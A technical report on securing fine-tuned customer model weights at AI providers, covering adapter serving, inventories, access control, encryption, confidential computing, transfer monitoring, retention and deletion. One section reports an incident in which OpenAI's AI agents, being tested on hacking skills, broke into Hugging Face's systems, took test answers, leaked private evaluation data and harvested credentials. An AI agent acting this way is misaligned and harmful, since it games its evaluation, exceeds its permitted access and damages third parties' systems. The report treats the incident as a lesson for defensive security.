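A server can answer requests for different customers in the same batch, because they all need the same calculation with the base weights W. The server does that part once for the whole batch. It then uses each customer's A and B to calculate BA times that customer's input, and adds the result to the base output. In the toy model, the base outputs (3, 3) for the input (1, 1). If one customer's adapter adds (1, 0) and another's adds (0, 2), the customers get (4, 3) and (3, 5) from the same copy of W. The server repeats this for every adapted matrix.

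An adapter adds little arithmetic. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter adds 262,144 multiplications to the base's 67 million, or 0.4%. Fetching different matrices for every request is harder to do efficiently, and several research systems address parts of this problem. According to *LoRazor* (2026), Punica introduced specialised code for mixed batches, and S-LoRA manages adapters and the model's working memory in a shared pool. dLoRA switches between merged and separate adapters as demand changes.

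A server can also hold only a limited number of adapters in memory. In *InfiniLoRA*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) calculated that 95 rank-64 adapters for Llama 3 70B fit into 100 gigabytes, but only 16 for Qwen3 30B A3B, a smaller model that splits its layers into 128 experts and needs a correction for each. If a customer's adapter isn't in memory, their request waits until the server has room to load it. In a test with 256 adapters for Mixtral, another expert-based model, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds when only a small fraction of the adapters fit in memory.

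Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?* gives a limit of 100 adapters per deployment. At that limit, 5,000 active customer models could run on 50 copies of the base model. Storing each customer's model as a complete set of weights would require at least 5,000 full models in memory.

It is harder to say how well this works with thousands of customers. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems and found that the typical main test used only 20 adapters, and that only ten systems had a test with 1,000 or more. Reported speeds ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times faster than vLLM, a popular serving program, but these figures can't be ranked because "vLLM" meant at least five different setups. Kliukovkin also found no public record of real language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used. Demand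 is probably uneven, since 1% of the 7,051 public adapters in the study received 30% of the downloads. That would help a provider, which could keep the popular adapters in memory.

### When providers merge

Merging an adapter into the base model makes sense when a customer has its own machines and sends them enough work, because no other customer would share the base model. Merging also avoids the slowdown that comes with separate adapters. According to Fireworks, this slowdown grows with the number of simultaneous requests, but the number of adapters loaded has little effect.

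The base model's number format can also determine the choice. Fireworks runs many of its models in eight-bit or four-bit precision by default, and it can't attach separate adapters to a base at those precisions. A customer must either use a 16-bit version of the base, which needs more memory, or merge the adapter into the base. Fireworks merges in 16 bits and then reduces the precision, which avoids the losses of merging directly into a four-bit base.

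Neither reason requires storing a merged file, since a live merge builds the weights in memory. A provider that merges this way should check that nothing writes the result to disk. Crash reports, saved images of running machines and caches that speed up restarts could all save a complete copy by accident.

Customers who want to run their fine-tuned model elsewhere need a complete copy of its weights. Fireworks has them download the adapter and the base model and merge the two on their own computers, so it doesn't store a merged file even when a customer exports a model. A provider that keeps its base model's weights secret can't offer this kind of export.

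### Keeping the base apart

Storing a customer's model as an adapter or delta protects the base model only if a thief who can read the adapter or delta can't also read the base. If both are in the same store under the same key, a single break-in exposes every customer's complete model, just as if the provider had stored complete copies. TensorDex, for example, stores its reference tensors in full alongside the deltas, which is harmless for public models but would leave a secret base unprotected.

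The provider therefore needs separate encryption keys for the base and the customer files, and separate accounts for using each key. The accounts that list, copy or delete customer files shouldn't be able to read the base, and neither should the program that backs those files up. If each store has a 0.1% yearly chance of a breach, as assumed earlier, and the breaches are independent, the chance that thieves break into both in the same year is one in a million. A shared administrator password could raise that chance back to 0.1%.

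Storing adapters separately from the base model does not prevent theft from the base store. The single stored copy of the base becomes the obvious target, so it should have the strictest protection the provider can manage. If that file is lost or damaged, no customer's model runs, and an attacker who altered it would change every customer's model at once. The provider therefore needs a protected backup and a way to check that the file hasn't changed. It must also keep that exact version for as long as any adapter depends on it, because an adapter may not work properly even on a slightly different release.

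While the base model is in use, every serving machine or group of machines holds a copy that an attacker could steal. In one of Chen and colleagues' setups, four pairs of graphics processors each held the 94-gigabyte Mixtral model, and these duplicates filled about half of the total memory. But the number of serving machines depends on traffic, not on how many customers have signed up, and storing a complete model for each customer would require at least as many machines.

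InfiniLoRA keeps adapters on separate servers from the base model, so an attacker who broke into one machine could get one or the other, but not both. At each layer that splits its work among experts, the machine running the base model sends its intermediate results to an adapter server, which calculates the correction and sends it back. Chen and colleagues designed this to save memory, and on average it handled three times as many requests within strict time limits. The adapter servers still handle intermediate results from customers' requests, and nobody appears to have tested how much of the base model an attacker could infer from them.

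## Controlling access to thousands of stored models

A provider first has to inventory its thousands of weight files and identify which ones would give a thief a working copy of a secret model. It can then rank the files by what they expose, reduce the number of accounts that can read the most valuable ones, encrypt each file under a separate key, and watch for unusual transfers. Encryption protects a model least while customers are using it, because the machine that runs the model has to decrypt it first.

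### Building the inventory

An inventory entry should tell someone who has never seen the file how much damage its theft would do and whom to call about it. The insurer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 might have this entry:

| Field | Example | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | GPT-4.1, April 2025 release | To see whether the base is secret |
| Training job | Claims letters, job 3, epoch 5 | To find other files from the same job |
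| File type | Adapter, rank 16 | To see whether the file runs alone |
| Locations | Main store in Ireland, two serving machines | To find every copy after a breach |
| Key | Customer-managed key 17 | To see who could decrypt the file |
| Owner | The insurer's claims department | To ask whether an odd transfer was genuine |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027 | To notice a file that has outlived its purpose |

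The entry for a delta also has to list its reference model. A hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets staff recognise the same file under another name.

Inventories tend to fail when they rely on people to fill them in. On Hugging Face, describing a model's origin is optional, which helps explain why only 25.8% of repositories have a usable record of it. Lan and colleagues found that even among the top fifth of repositories by downloads, 54.3% lacked one, as did more than 88% of those below the 40th percentile. Existing records are often wrong because users copy them from other repositories or edit them by hand.

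If the service with 60,000 files kept records this poor, its staff would not know the base model of about 44,500 of them. The gaps would probably be worst among abandoned files, which nobody is likely to check.

A fine-tuning service should do much better, because its own software starts each job and has the customer's identity, the base model and the settings. The software can create the entry first and block any weights from being saved without one. Gaps are more likely to appear later, when someone copies a model to another subscription, merges an adapter, converts a file to a new format or restores a backup. The tool for each task has to create a new entry and link it to the original.

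The provider also needs to compare the inventory with the files in storage, perhaps every night, and investigate any file that has no entry. File sizes help with this, because a 141-gigabyte file in a folder of 0.41-gigabyte adapters is almost certainly a complete copy of the model.

Staff can often work out the origin of an unlabelled complete copy by comparing its weights with those of known models. A closed service offers few base models, so checking each of 60,000 models against the eleven on Microsoft's list would take 660,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of stored models would take about 1.8 billion. Adapters are harder to identify because the shapes of their matrices narrow down the base model but can't distinguish two releases with the same architecture.

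The inventory would also help a thief, since it shows where the complete copies are and which customer owns each model. Most staff need only one entry at a time, so few accounts should be able to search or download the whole list.

### Ranking files by what they expose

The base model, merged copies and full fine-tunes should rank highest, because a thief needs only one of these files to have a secret model. Even the 600 complete copies in the earlier example would be few enough for staff to check individually.

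The next priority is files that a thief could turn into a customer's working model with at most a free download. These include full fine-tunes of open-weight models, and adapters or deltas for those models. An adapter that needs a secret base model can usually rank lowest, but the provider should rank it higher if the training data was sensitive. For example, a thief who later gets the base could test whether a hospital's training data included a particular patient's record.

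Some files, such as an adapter and its base model, are more dangerous together, so the provider should rank each account by everything it can read. An account that can read the adapters in one store and the base model in another belongs in the top rank, no matter how well separated the two stores are.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes close to requiring an inventory, but only for the most advanced models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Providers may comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later.

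ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Code requires providers to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store the weights of unreleased models. Providers must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage, and protect weights in transit, at rest and in temporary storage. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that providers must specify which attackers they intend to stop and must protect against insider threats. The registry is narrower than the inventory above, which also records jobs, owners and expiry dates.

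Few stored models fall under these rules. The chairs who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. That probably exempts GPT-4o and possibly GPT-5, along with nearly all fine-tunes of Llama or Qwen.

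For a closed model that is still ahead of the open ones, the Code's wording probably covers complete customer copies. The security commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, which suggests that a model customers can only use remotely still counts as unreleased. Under the Code's own terms, readers should also interpret it in light of its aim, which is to reduce systemic risk. A stolen merged copy poses almost the same risk as a stolen base model, so leaving merged copies out of the registry would be hard to justify. The case for listing adapters is weaker, because nobody can run an adapter without its base model.

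California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is less specific. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Developers choose the practices themselves, and the law doesn't require a registry.

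A complete customer copy of a covered model probably falls within the California law too. The law adds the computing power of any later fine-tuning by the developer to that of the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy is also over the threshold. A lawyer could object that a model trained to write claims letters is no longer "designed for generality of output", as the definition requires. The customer doesn't take on the developer's duties, because it hasn't used that much computing power itself, and neither does a cloud company that only hosts the model. Those duties stay with the company that trained the model, even when another company stores the copies.

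SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk. If a thief copied every customer's model without causing such harm, the provider might not have to report it under SB 53, though contracts or privacy laws could still require the provider to tell its customers.

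### Narrowing access

Most programs in a fine-tuning service need only one customer's files at a time. A training job must read the base model and perhaps the customer's previous checkpoint, and write new files to that customer's folder. The billing system needs file sizes and the deletion program needs permission to delete, but neither needs to read the weights.

The provider can limit each job's access by issuing a credential that opens only one customer's files and expires when the job ends. In the example service, a stolen credential of this kind would open 12 files for a few hours, while a stolen permanent account shared by all jobs would open 60,000 files until someone noticed. A server that runs 100 adapters on one base model needs wider access, but still only to a small fraction of the store.

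Staff rarely need access to the weights. An engineer investigating a customer's complaint usually only needs to query the model, which doesn't require copying it. For the exceptions, a provider could borrow the procedure Microsoft uses when employees review prompts flagged for abuse. The reviewers work on specially secured computers, look up individual requests by ID, and get temporary access only after a team manager approves it. For files in the top rank, a provider could require a second approval from outside the team.

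Permissions also accumulate as people change jobs and projects end. The provider can use access logs to find permissions that nobody has used for, say, three months, and remove them with little risk of disrupting anyone's work.

### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means storing a file in scrambled form, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud services commonly use two levels of keys:

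1. The storage software encrypts each file with its own data key.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a master key, and the software stores the result beside the file.
3. To open the file, a program asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The key service checks the program's permissions and logs the request.

This arrangement protects against someone who steals a disk or finds a folder with the wrong permissions, but not against an attacker who controls an account that can use the key service. Using a separate master key for each customer limits the damage, because an attacker with access to one customer's key can decrypt only that customer's files.

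Microsoft encrypts stored customer data with AES-256, a standard cipher, using keys that it manages. Customers can add a customer-managed key, although some preview features don't support one. The customer can then see when the provider's software uses that key and revoke it if something looks wrong. But the software must use the key whenever it loads the model, so an attacker who controls the software can use the key too.

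When customers manage the encryption keys for files that each contain a complete copy of a secret model, the developer depends partly on how well each customer protects its key. A thief with the key still needs the encrypted file, which the provider holds. Microsoft also encrypts all stored data with its own keys. If the two layers of encryption are independent, a thief would need the file and both keys.

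Microsoft says that fine-tuned models are encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". Running a large model on encrypted weights would be far too slow, so the serving machine has to decrypt them first. Encryption at rest therefore protects idle models, such as abandoned experiments, more completely than models in use. A model that an insurer uses around the clock may sit in memory in readable form all year.

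### Confidential computing and the Weight Custody Manifest

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model runs. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor's hardware that isolates a program and its memory from other software, including the operating system. This should prevent the machine's administrators, or an intruder with the same privileges, from reading the decrypted weights.

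The key holder has to know that the protected environment is real before releasing the key. The hardware provides evidence through attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The statement includes a "measurement", a code that changes if anyone alters the software.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard in 2026 for using this evidence to control access to weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, as a way for developers to control where others can decrypt their models. It works as follows:

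1. The developer prepares a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.
2. A serving machine asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor signs a statement containing the challenge and the measurement. The manifest can require evidence from the graphics processor as well.
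4. The key service checks the signatures, confirms that the evidence is fresh and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can open it.

The one-time challenge stops a thief from reusing old evidence, and the last step stops someone who passes on another machine's evidence from receiving a readable key. Permission also expires. A machine that fails to renew it on time must stop serving the model and erase the key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique.

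OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the key service and the serving machine as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and never loads a model. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the graphics processor's cryptographic checks. The demonstration and tests therefore check that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that real hardware keeps the weights secret.

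Real hardware also has weaknesses. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the chip's signing key. The approved software may also have a function for exporting weights, which a correct measurement doesn't disable.

Training software needs such a function to save checkpoints. A provider would have to approve a version that saves only encrypted files, and keep control of the encryption keys. The standard's tests do cover "derivative lineage", the link between a model and versions made from it, which could help apply the base model's restrictions to a customer's copy.

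The standard would be most useful where a secret model runs on machines that its developer doesn't control. On the provider's own machines, confidential computing mainly protects against administrators and intruders, and the provider could first use it on the servers that hold a secret base model. The standard is still a preview, so for now providers have to rely mainly on access controls.

### Monitoring transfers

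An unusually large transfer is the simplest sign that someone is stealing a complete model. As in the earlier example, a 141-gigabyte transfer stands out in a service that creates 68 gigabytes of adapters a day, but not in one that creates 23 terabytes of complete copies a day.

A thief could take the file in pieces. Spread over 30 days, a complete copy is 4.7 gigabytes a day, which is 7% of the adapter service's daily volume but only 0.02% of the other service's. Limits should therefore apply to each account separately, and should cover totals over several weeks as well as single transfers. An account that normally reads one or two adapters a day would stand out at 4.7 gigabytes, even if the service's total volume looked normal.

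Transfer size is much less useful for spotting adapter theft. One customer's 12 adapters total about 5 gigabytes, which a busy server might load in minutes. The number of customers whose files an account reads is a better signal. A training job should need only one customer's files, so a job account that opens files from 50 customers in an hour needs immediate attention, even if it moves little data.

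Exports are a bigger problem because they make large outgoing transfers look normal. If 20 customers a day each downloaded a complete 141-gigabyte copy, legitimate traffic would total 2.8 terabytes, and a thief with a stolen login would look like another customer. If the service exported only adapters, as Fireworks does, the same 20 downloads would total about 8 gigabytes, and a 141-gigabyte download would again be suspicious.

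A provider that has to export complete copies can send them all through one channel that checks the inventory and refuses any file made from a secret base, since no customer should be exporting a secret model. The provider can also ask the owner to confirm the first download to a new address.

Monitoring also has to produce few enough alarms for staff to handle. If programs open 2,000 weight files a day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 20 false alarms a day and may soon stop reading them carefully. A provider can get fewer false alarms by storing a few decoys, which are fake models that belong to no customer. Apart from backups and routine scans, no legitimate program has a reason to open them.

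### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores both private and public models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

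Hugging Face gave a firmer answer on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and no other customer content. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. By this account, they did not access any customer's private weights.

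OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained "limited private data" and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also collected credentials for databases, cloud services and code repositories from machines in four regions.

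Credentials that broad might have opened private models too, if the agents had been looking for them. The evidence about what they took is also limited, because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions using only the records it could recover. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing was taken. It is reasonable to believe that private weights were not taken, but outsiders can't confirm it.

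Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Much of the activity had happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI announced tighter control over access to its own models' weights. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype mainly responsible for the breach, and restricted researchers' access to it. To lock down a customer's model as quickly, a provider has to know where all the copies are.

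## Setting retention periods for models and checkpoints

A retention period is how long a provider keeps a file before deleting it, and it largely determines how many files a thief could find. Intermediate checkpoints need only a short period, because they are rarely useful for more than a few weeks. Finished models need a longer one, since a customer's business may depend on them. Most large services have published rules for when customers lose access to a fine-tuned model, but few have said when they delete the weights.

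### How the period sets the size of the store

Once a service has been running for longer than its retention period, the number of files it holds is:

files held = files created per day × days kept

Suppose a service runs 1,000 jobs a day and keeps three checkpoints from each, creating 3,000 files a day. That many jobs is realistic for a large provider, since OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" of models in about eight months works out to at least 800 a day. The table shows how much the service would store if every customer fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

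| Days kept | Files held | Size as rank-16 adapters | Size as complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21,000 | 9 TB | 3 PB |
| 30 | 90,000 | 37 TB | 13 PB |
| 365 | 1,095,000 | 450 TB | 155 PB |
| 1,095 (three years) | 3,285,000 | 1.4 PB | 464 PB |

With a 30-day retention period, the store stops growing after the first month, because 3,000 old files expire each day as 3,000 new ones arrive. A service that deletes nothing would have about 3.3 million files after three years and 4.4 million after four. The smaller service with 5,000 customers had 60,000 files from a year of jobs. With a 30-day period, it would have about 4,900.

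Shorter retention periods also reduce each customer's risk. If a store has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach each year, as assumed earlier, a file kept for 30 days has about a 0.008% chance of being in the store during a breach, compared with 0.3% for a file kept for three years. Shorter periods also reduce the number of misplaced files. At the earlier rate of one in 10,000, the 30-day store has about nine and the three-year store about 330.

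Short periods mainly protect customers. The developer of a secret base model gains little unless they remove the last complete copy.

### What the services have published

Fireworks has the clearest rule. According to its *Secure Training*, it keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days so that customers can retrieve or restart a job, then deletes them. Customers can ask their account team to delete them sooner. For customers who write their own training programs, Fireworks applies the same 30 days to "checkpoints" in general. These customers should check whether that includes the last checkpoint, which may be their finished model.

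Thinking Machines' Tinker keeps a checkpoint until the customer deletes it, unless the customer sets an expiry time. Customers can set this time when they save the checkpoint, and change or remove it later. The company also limits storage through its pricing. Its *What's new* describes a free plan that covers 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints per organisation, whichever comes first. When a customer reaches either limit, the training session saves one last checkpoint and stops, which gives customers a strong reason to delete old checkpoints.

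Customers on the paid plan have much less reason to delete adapters. Additional storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month, so keeping a 0.41-gigabyte adapter costs about 50 cents a year, which is less than the cost of the staff time needed to decide whether to delete it.

If a deployed model gets no requests for 15 days in a row, Microsoft deletes the deployment but keeps the model, so the 15-day rule is not a retention period for the model. The customer can deploy it again at any time. The rule saves customers money because they pay by the hour for a deployment even when it is idle. Deleting the deployment also removes the decrypted weights from the serving machine's memory. As of May 2026, Microsoft's manual gave no period after which the stored model file expires.

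Amazon also publishes rules on access to models it is retiring. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers base models that joined its Bedrock service on or after September 7, 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones. Under both, a model due for retirement first enters a "Legacy" state. Customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on it, but they can still deploy versions they fine-tuned earlier. They may lose access to the model if they don't use it for 15 days. At the end-of-life date, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with its developer.

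The newer rules can give customers much less warning. Older models spend at least six months in the Legacy state, while some newer ones will spend only 45 days there. Neither version of the rules gives a deletion date for customers' own models. AWS's *Delete a custom model* (2026) describes deletion as something the customer does.

Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* explains that a tuning job saves about one checkpoint per epoch, up to around ten, and that customers can turn off the intermediate ones. With those off, an eight-epoch job leaves one file instead of eight. The guide gives no expiry period for checkpoints, and copying a model copies all of its checkpoints. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, customers have been able to copy tuned Gemini 3 models to Google's global region since November 2, 2026, so a single copy could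 add several files.

Google Cloud's published definition of retirement covers only base models, so it is less clear what happens to a tuned Gemini model when its base retires. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that a tuned model's expiry date matched the base model's discontinuation date. That suggests Google ties the two together, but the reply on Google's forum didn't confirm it. Another customer, who ran a production service on tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked the same question in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints* and had no answer as of April 2026.

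### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, first for new jobs and then for the models customers have already made. The table combines the dates OpenAI listed in August 2026 with those it listed in November.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
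| October 23, 2026 | Use of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| January 6, 2027 | All new jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | Use of fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

OpenAI generally lets customers use a fine-tuned model until it retires the base model. For two old models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, it scheduled the fine-tuned versions to last 25 days longer than the base. A customer who starts a GPT-4.1 fine-tuning job just before the January 6 cutoff will have about a week to use the resulting model.

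None of these is a date for deleting weights. As of November, OpenAI defined a shutdown only as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, the interface customers' software uses. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, which requires OpenAI to keep the weights.

The closest OpenAI comes to a rule about the files is in its guide to data controls, which lists the data stored for fine-tuning jobs as kept "until deleted" without specifying whether that includes the weights. According to an unofficial reply in the forum thread *How long are fine tuned models retained?*, there is no defined period. The most likely reading is that the weights stay in storage after a shutdown until the customer or OpenAI deletes them. A customer who wants a model gone should delete it before the shutdown, in case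 it can't be deleted once access ends.

After the shutdown, the stored file is almost useless to an ordinary customer, but a thief who had the base model could still run it.

### When the base model retires

Microsoft keeps some fine-tuned models running for longer. According to davevoutila, customers can use fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until March 31, 2027, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models for a year after training on them ends. This helps customers, but it also requires Microsoft to keep the base weights for that long. A few customers who are slow to switch models could keep a secret base model on the provider's servers after it would otherwise have been removed.

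Customers depend less on the provider when the base model is open-weight. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists twenty base models that Tinker retired on June 12, 2026, including Llama 3.3 70B. It recommends replacements but doesn't cover checkpoints made from the old models. A customer who exported an adapter can still run it on a public copy of the base, but one who left it on Tinker may not be able to use it there.

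Developers' promises to preserve retired models probably don't cover customers' fine-tuned versions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but a private fine-tune isn't publicly released. The promise could still help a customer indirectly, since an old adapter could run again on the preserved base model if somebody had kept the adapter too.

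### Reasons to keep files

The most common reasons to keep a checkpoint are to restart a failed job from its saved training state and to return to an earlier version if the new one turns out worse. Both needs usually end within weeks of a successful job.

A customer who deletes a checkpoint too early can often recreate it by retraining, if they still have the original training data and the provider still offers training on that base model. Microsoft says that repeating a job with the same settings and seed (the number that fixes its random choices) should give the same results, though they might differ in rare cases. OpenAI's customers will lose this option on January 6, so they should be careful about what they delete in the weeks before then.

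Audits can justify keeping a finished model for years. Suppose a customer complains that an insurer refused a claim two years ago based on its fine-tuned model's output. An auditor could answer many questions from a record of the base version, settings and test results, which takes up only a few kilobytes, but would need the weights to run the claim through the same model again. This is a reason to keep models that influenced decisions, but not intermediate checkpoints that nobody used.

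Investigators may also need old weights after a break-in. If an intruder has altered a model, its hash will no longer match the one in the inventory, but investigators need a clean copy to find out what changed. A provider that discovers a breach four months later will have no clean copy if it deletes every older version after 30 days. Keeping one protected copy of each deployed model would solve most of this problem.

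A legal hold is an instruction to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit or an official investigation, and it overrides the normal retention period. OpenAI makes a similar exception for its abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people. The same exception makes sense for weights. The inventory should record which files a hold covers, who requested it and when someone will review it. Otherwise a dispute over one customer's 12 files could stop deletion across the whole store, and staff might forget to restart it.

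Customers also build products on these models and may have no quick replacement. Microsoft customers have put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to davevoutila. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing spent on them would be wasted. A provider that deletes a model without enough warning could harm its customer more than an unlikely theft would.

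### Reasons to delete them

The case for deleting a model trained on personal data gets stronger as the file ages, because the customer usually needs the model less while the training data may stay just as sensitive. A hospital might stop using a model after a year, but ten years later a thief could still test whether a patient's record was in its training data. The model's abilities lose value much faster, as newer open-weight models overtake it.

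Old files are also harder to look after. The employee who requested the fine-tuning job may have left, leaving nobody to confirm whether an unusual download was legitimate. The provider still has to maintain the file's encryption key, permissions and inventory entry. Storage is seldom the main cost for adapters, but storing a complete 141-gigabyte copy of a model would cost about $170 a year at Tinker's rate.

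### Recommended periods

A provider could start with the periods below and adjust them to its contracts and its customers' habits. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

| File | How long to keep it | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | 30 days | When the job ends |
| Final model in use | As long as the customer uses it, with a yearly confirmation | When the job ends |
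| Idle model | Archive after 90 days, delete after 13 months | At the customer's last request |
| Model from a closed account | 30 days | When the account closes |

Fireworks already keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days, so that period is workable for a commercial service. It gives customers time to test the finished model and return to an earlier checkpoint if they find a problem. Files with the Adam optimizer's running averages are about five times larger and are needed only to resume training exactly, so the provider could delete them a week after the job succeeds. A customer who prefers an intermediate checkpoint could mark it as the final model to keep it longer.

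A final model shouldn't expire while a customer relies on it. The provider could ask the owner once a year whether the model is still needed, which would also keep the contact details current. When a customer replaces one version with another, the provider could keep the old one for 90 days in case the customer is unhappy with the new one. If the provider ends access because it is retiring the base model, it should state in its notice when it will delete the customer's files. Deleting them 90 days after the shutdown would leave time to arrange an extension or an audit copy.

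Idle models need a long limit because some are seasonal. A tax adviser might use a model only in April, and a 90-day limit would delete it before the next tax season. A thirteen-month limit covers a full year with some margin. After 90 days without use, the provider can archive the model by removing serving machines' permission to read it until the customer asks for it back. The provider should count only real customer requests as use, because an hourly automatic test would otherwise prevent an abandoned model from ever reaching the limit. It should also warn the customer well before the deletion date.

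Models from closed accounts can be deleted sooner, since nobody is using them or watching for misuse. Keeping them for thirty days leaves time to reverse an accidental closure or resolve a payment dispute. If the base model is public, customers can also use that time to download their adapters.

The idle limit has the largest effect on the store's size. Suppose at the service with 1,000 jobs a day, customers never use 80% of final models after training and use the rest for two years. The calculation leaves out closed accounts and legal holds.

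| Files | Idle limit of 13 months | Idle limit of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints (2,000 a day for 30 days) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Final models never used (800 a day) | 316,000 | 72,000 |
| Final models used for two years (200 a day) | 225,000 | 164,000 |
| **Total** | **601,000** | **296,000** |

With the 13-month limit, the store levels off at about 600,000 files, less than a fifth of what it would hold after three years if the provider deleted nothing. Over half are models nobody ever used. The provider could cut that number by asking customers, when a job ends, whether they want to keep the result. If it deleted unused models after 90 days and kept the 13-month limit for models with a history of real use, the total would fall to 357,000, and the tax adviser's model would still be there in April.

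Before deleting a file, the deletion program has to check whether another file depends on it. If the provider stored a final model as a delta from an earlier checkpoint, deleting that checkpoint after 30 days would make the final model unreadable. The provider would first have to store the final model again as a delta from the base model.

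## Deleting a customer model and showing that it is gone

A provider can delete every copy of a customer's model that it knows about, and make leftover encrypted copies unreadable by destroying their keys. Deletion can take about six months because deleted files are slow to disappear from backups. Logs, certificates and audits can show that the provider followed the procedure, but they can't show that nobody made another copy.

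### The deletion procedure

Suppose the insurer discovers that its claims letters contained medical details that it had no right to use, and it wants its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gone. The provider and the insurer need to work through these steps:

1. List every file from the job, check that no legal hold covers them, and block new copies, exports and training jobs that use them.
2. Delete every deployment of the model.
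3. Delete the final model, its checkpoints, any merged copies, and the copies in other regions and subscriptions.
4. Find the models that someone fine-tuned from these files, and decide whether to delete them too.
5. Clear caches, local disks and the memory of serving machines.
6. Destroy the encryption keys that nothing else uses, and wait for the backups to expire.
7. Record what happened at each step.

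Microsoft enforces part of this order by preventing customers from deleting a fine-tuned model that still has a deployment. Stopping after step 2 is an easier mistake to make. AWS's *Delete a custom model deployment* warns that deleting a deployment leaves the underlying model in storage. The insurer should also delete the training and validation files it uploaded, since they contain the medical details in plain text.

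Someone with access to the Swedish office's subscription has to delete the copy there. If the Swedish team has run two more training jobs on its copy, with three checkpoints from each, there are another six files that head office may not know about.

Microsoft's names for fine-tuned models include the base model and the ID of the job that made them. To find later models, staff have to search the job records for any job that started from one of the insurer's files, then search again for jobs that started from the models those jobs produced. The insurer probably can't keep these later models, because they started from weights already trained on the letters, though a customer that only wants to save storage can. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of its training data in its answers. It advises customers who trained on confidential data by mistake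 to delete the model, filter the data and train a new one.

Temporary copies are easy to miss in step 5. Fireworks AI says that the results of a training operation can stay available for retries after the operation ends, and that some copies may not be deleted immediately. A provider should restart or wipe the serving machines and check for saved machine images and crash reports.

### What customers can delete themselves

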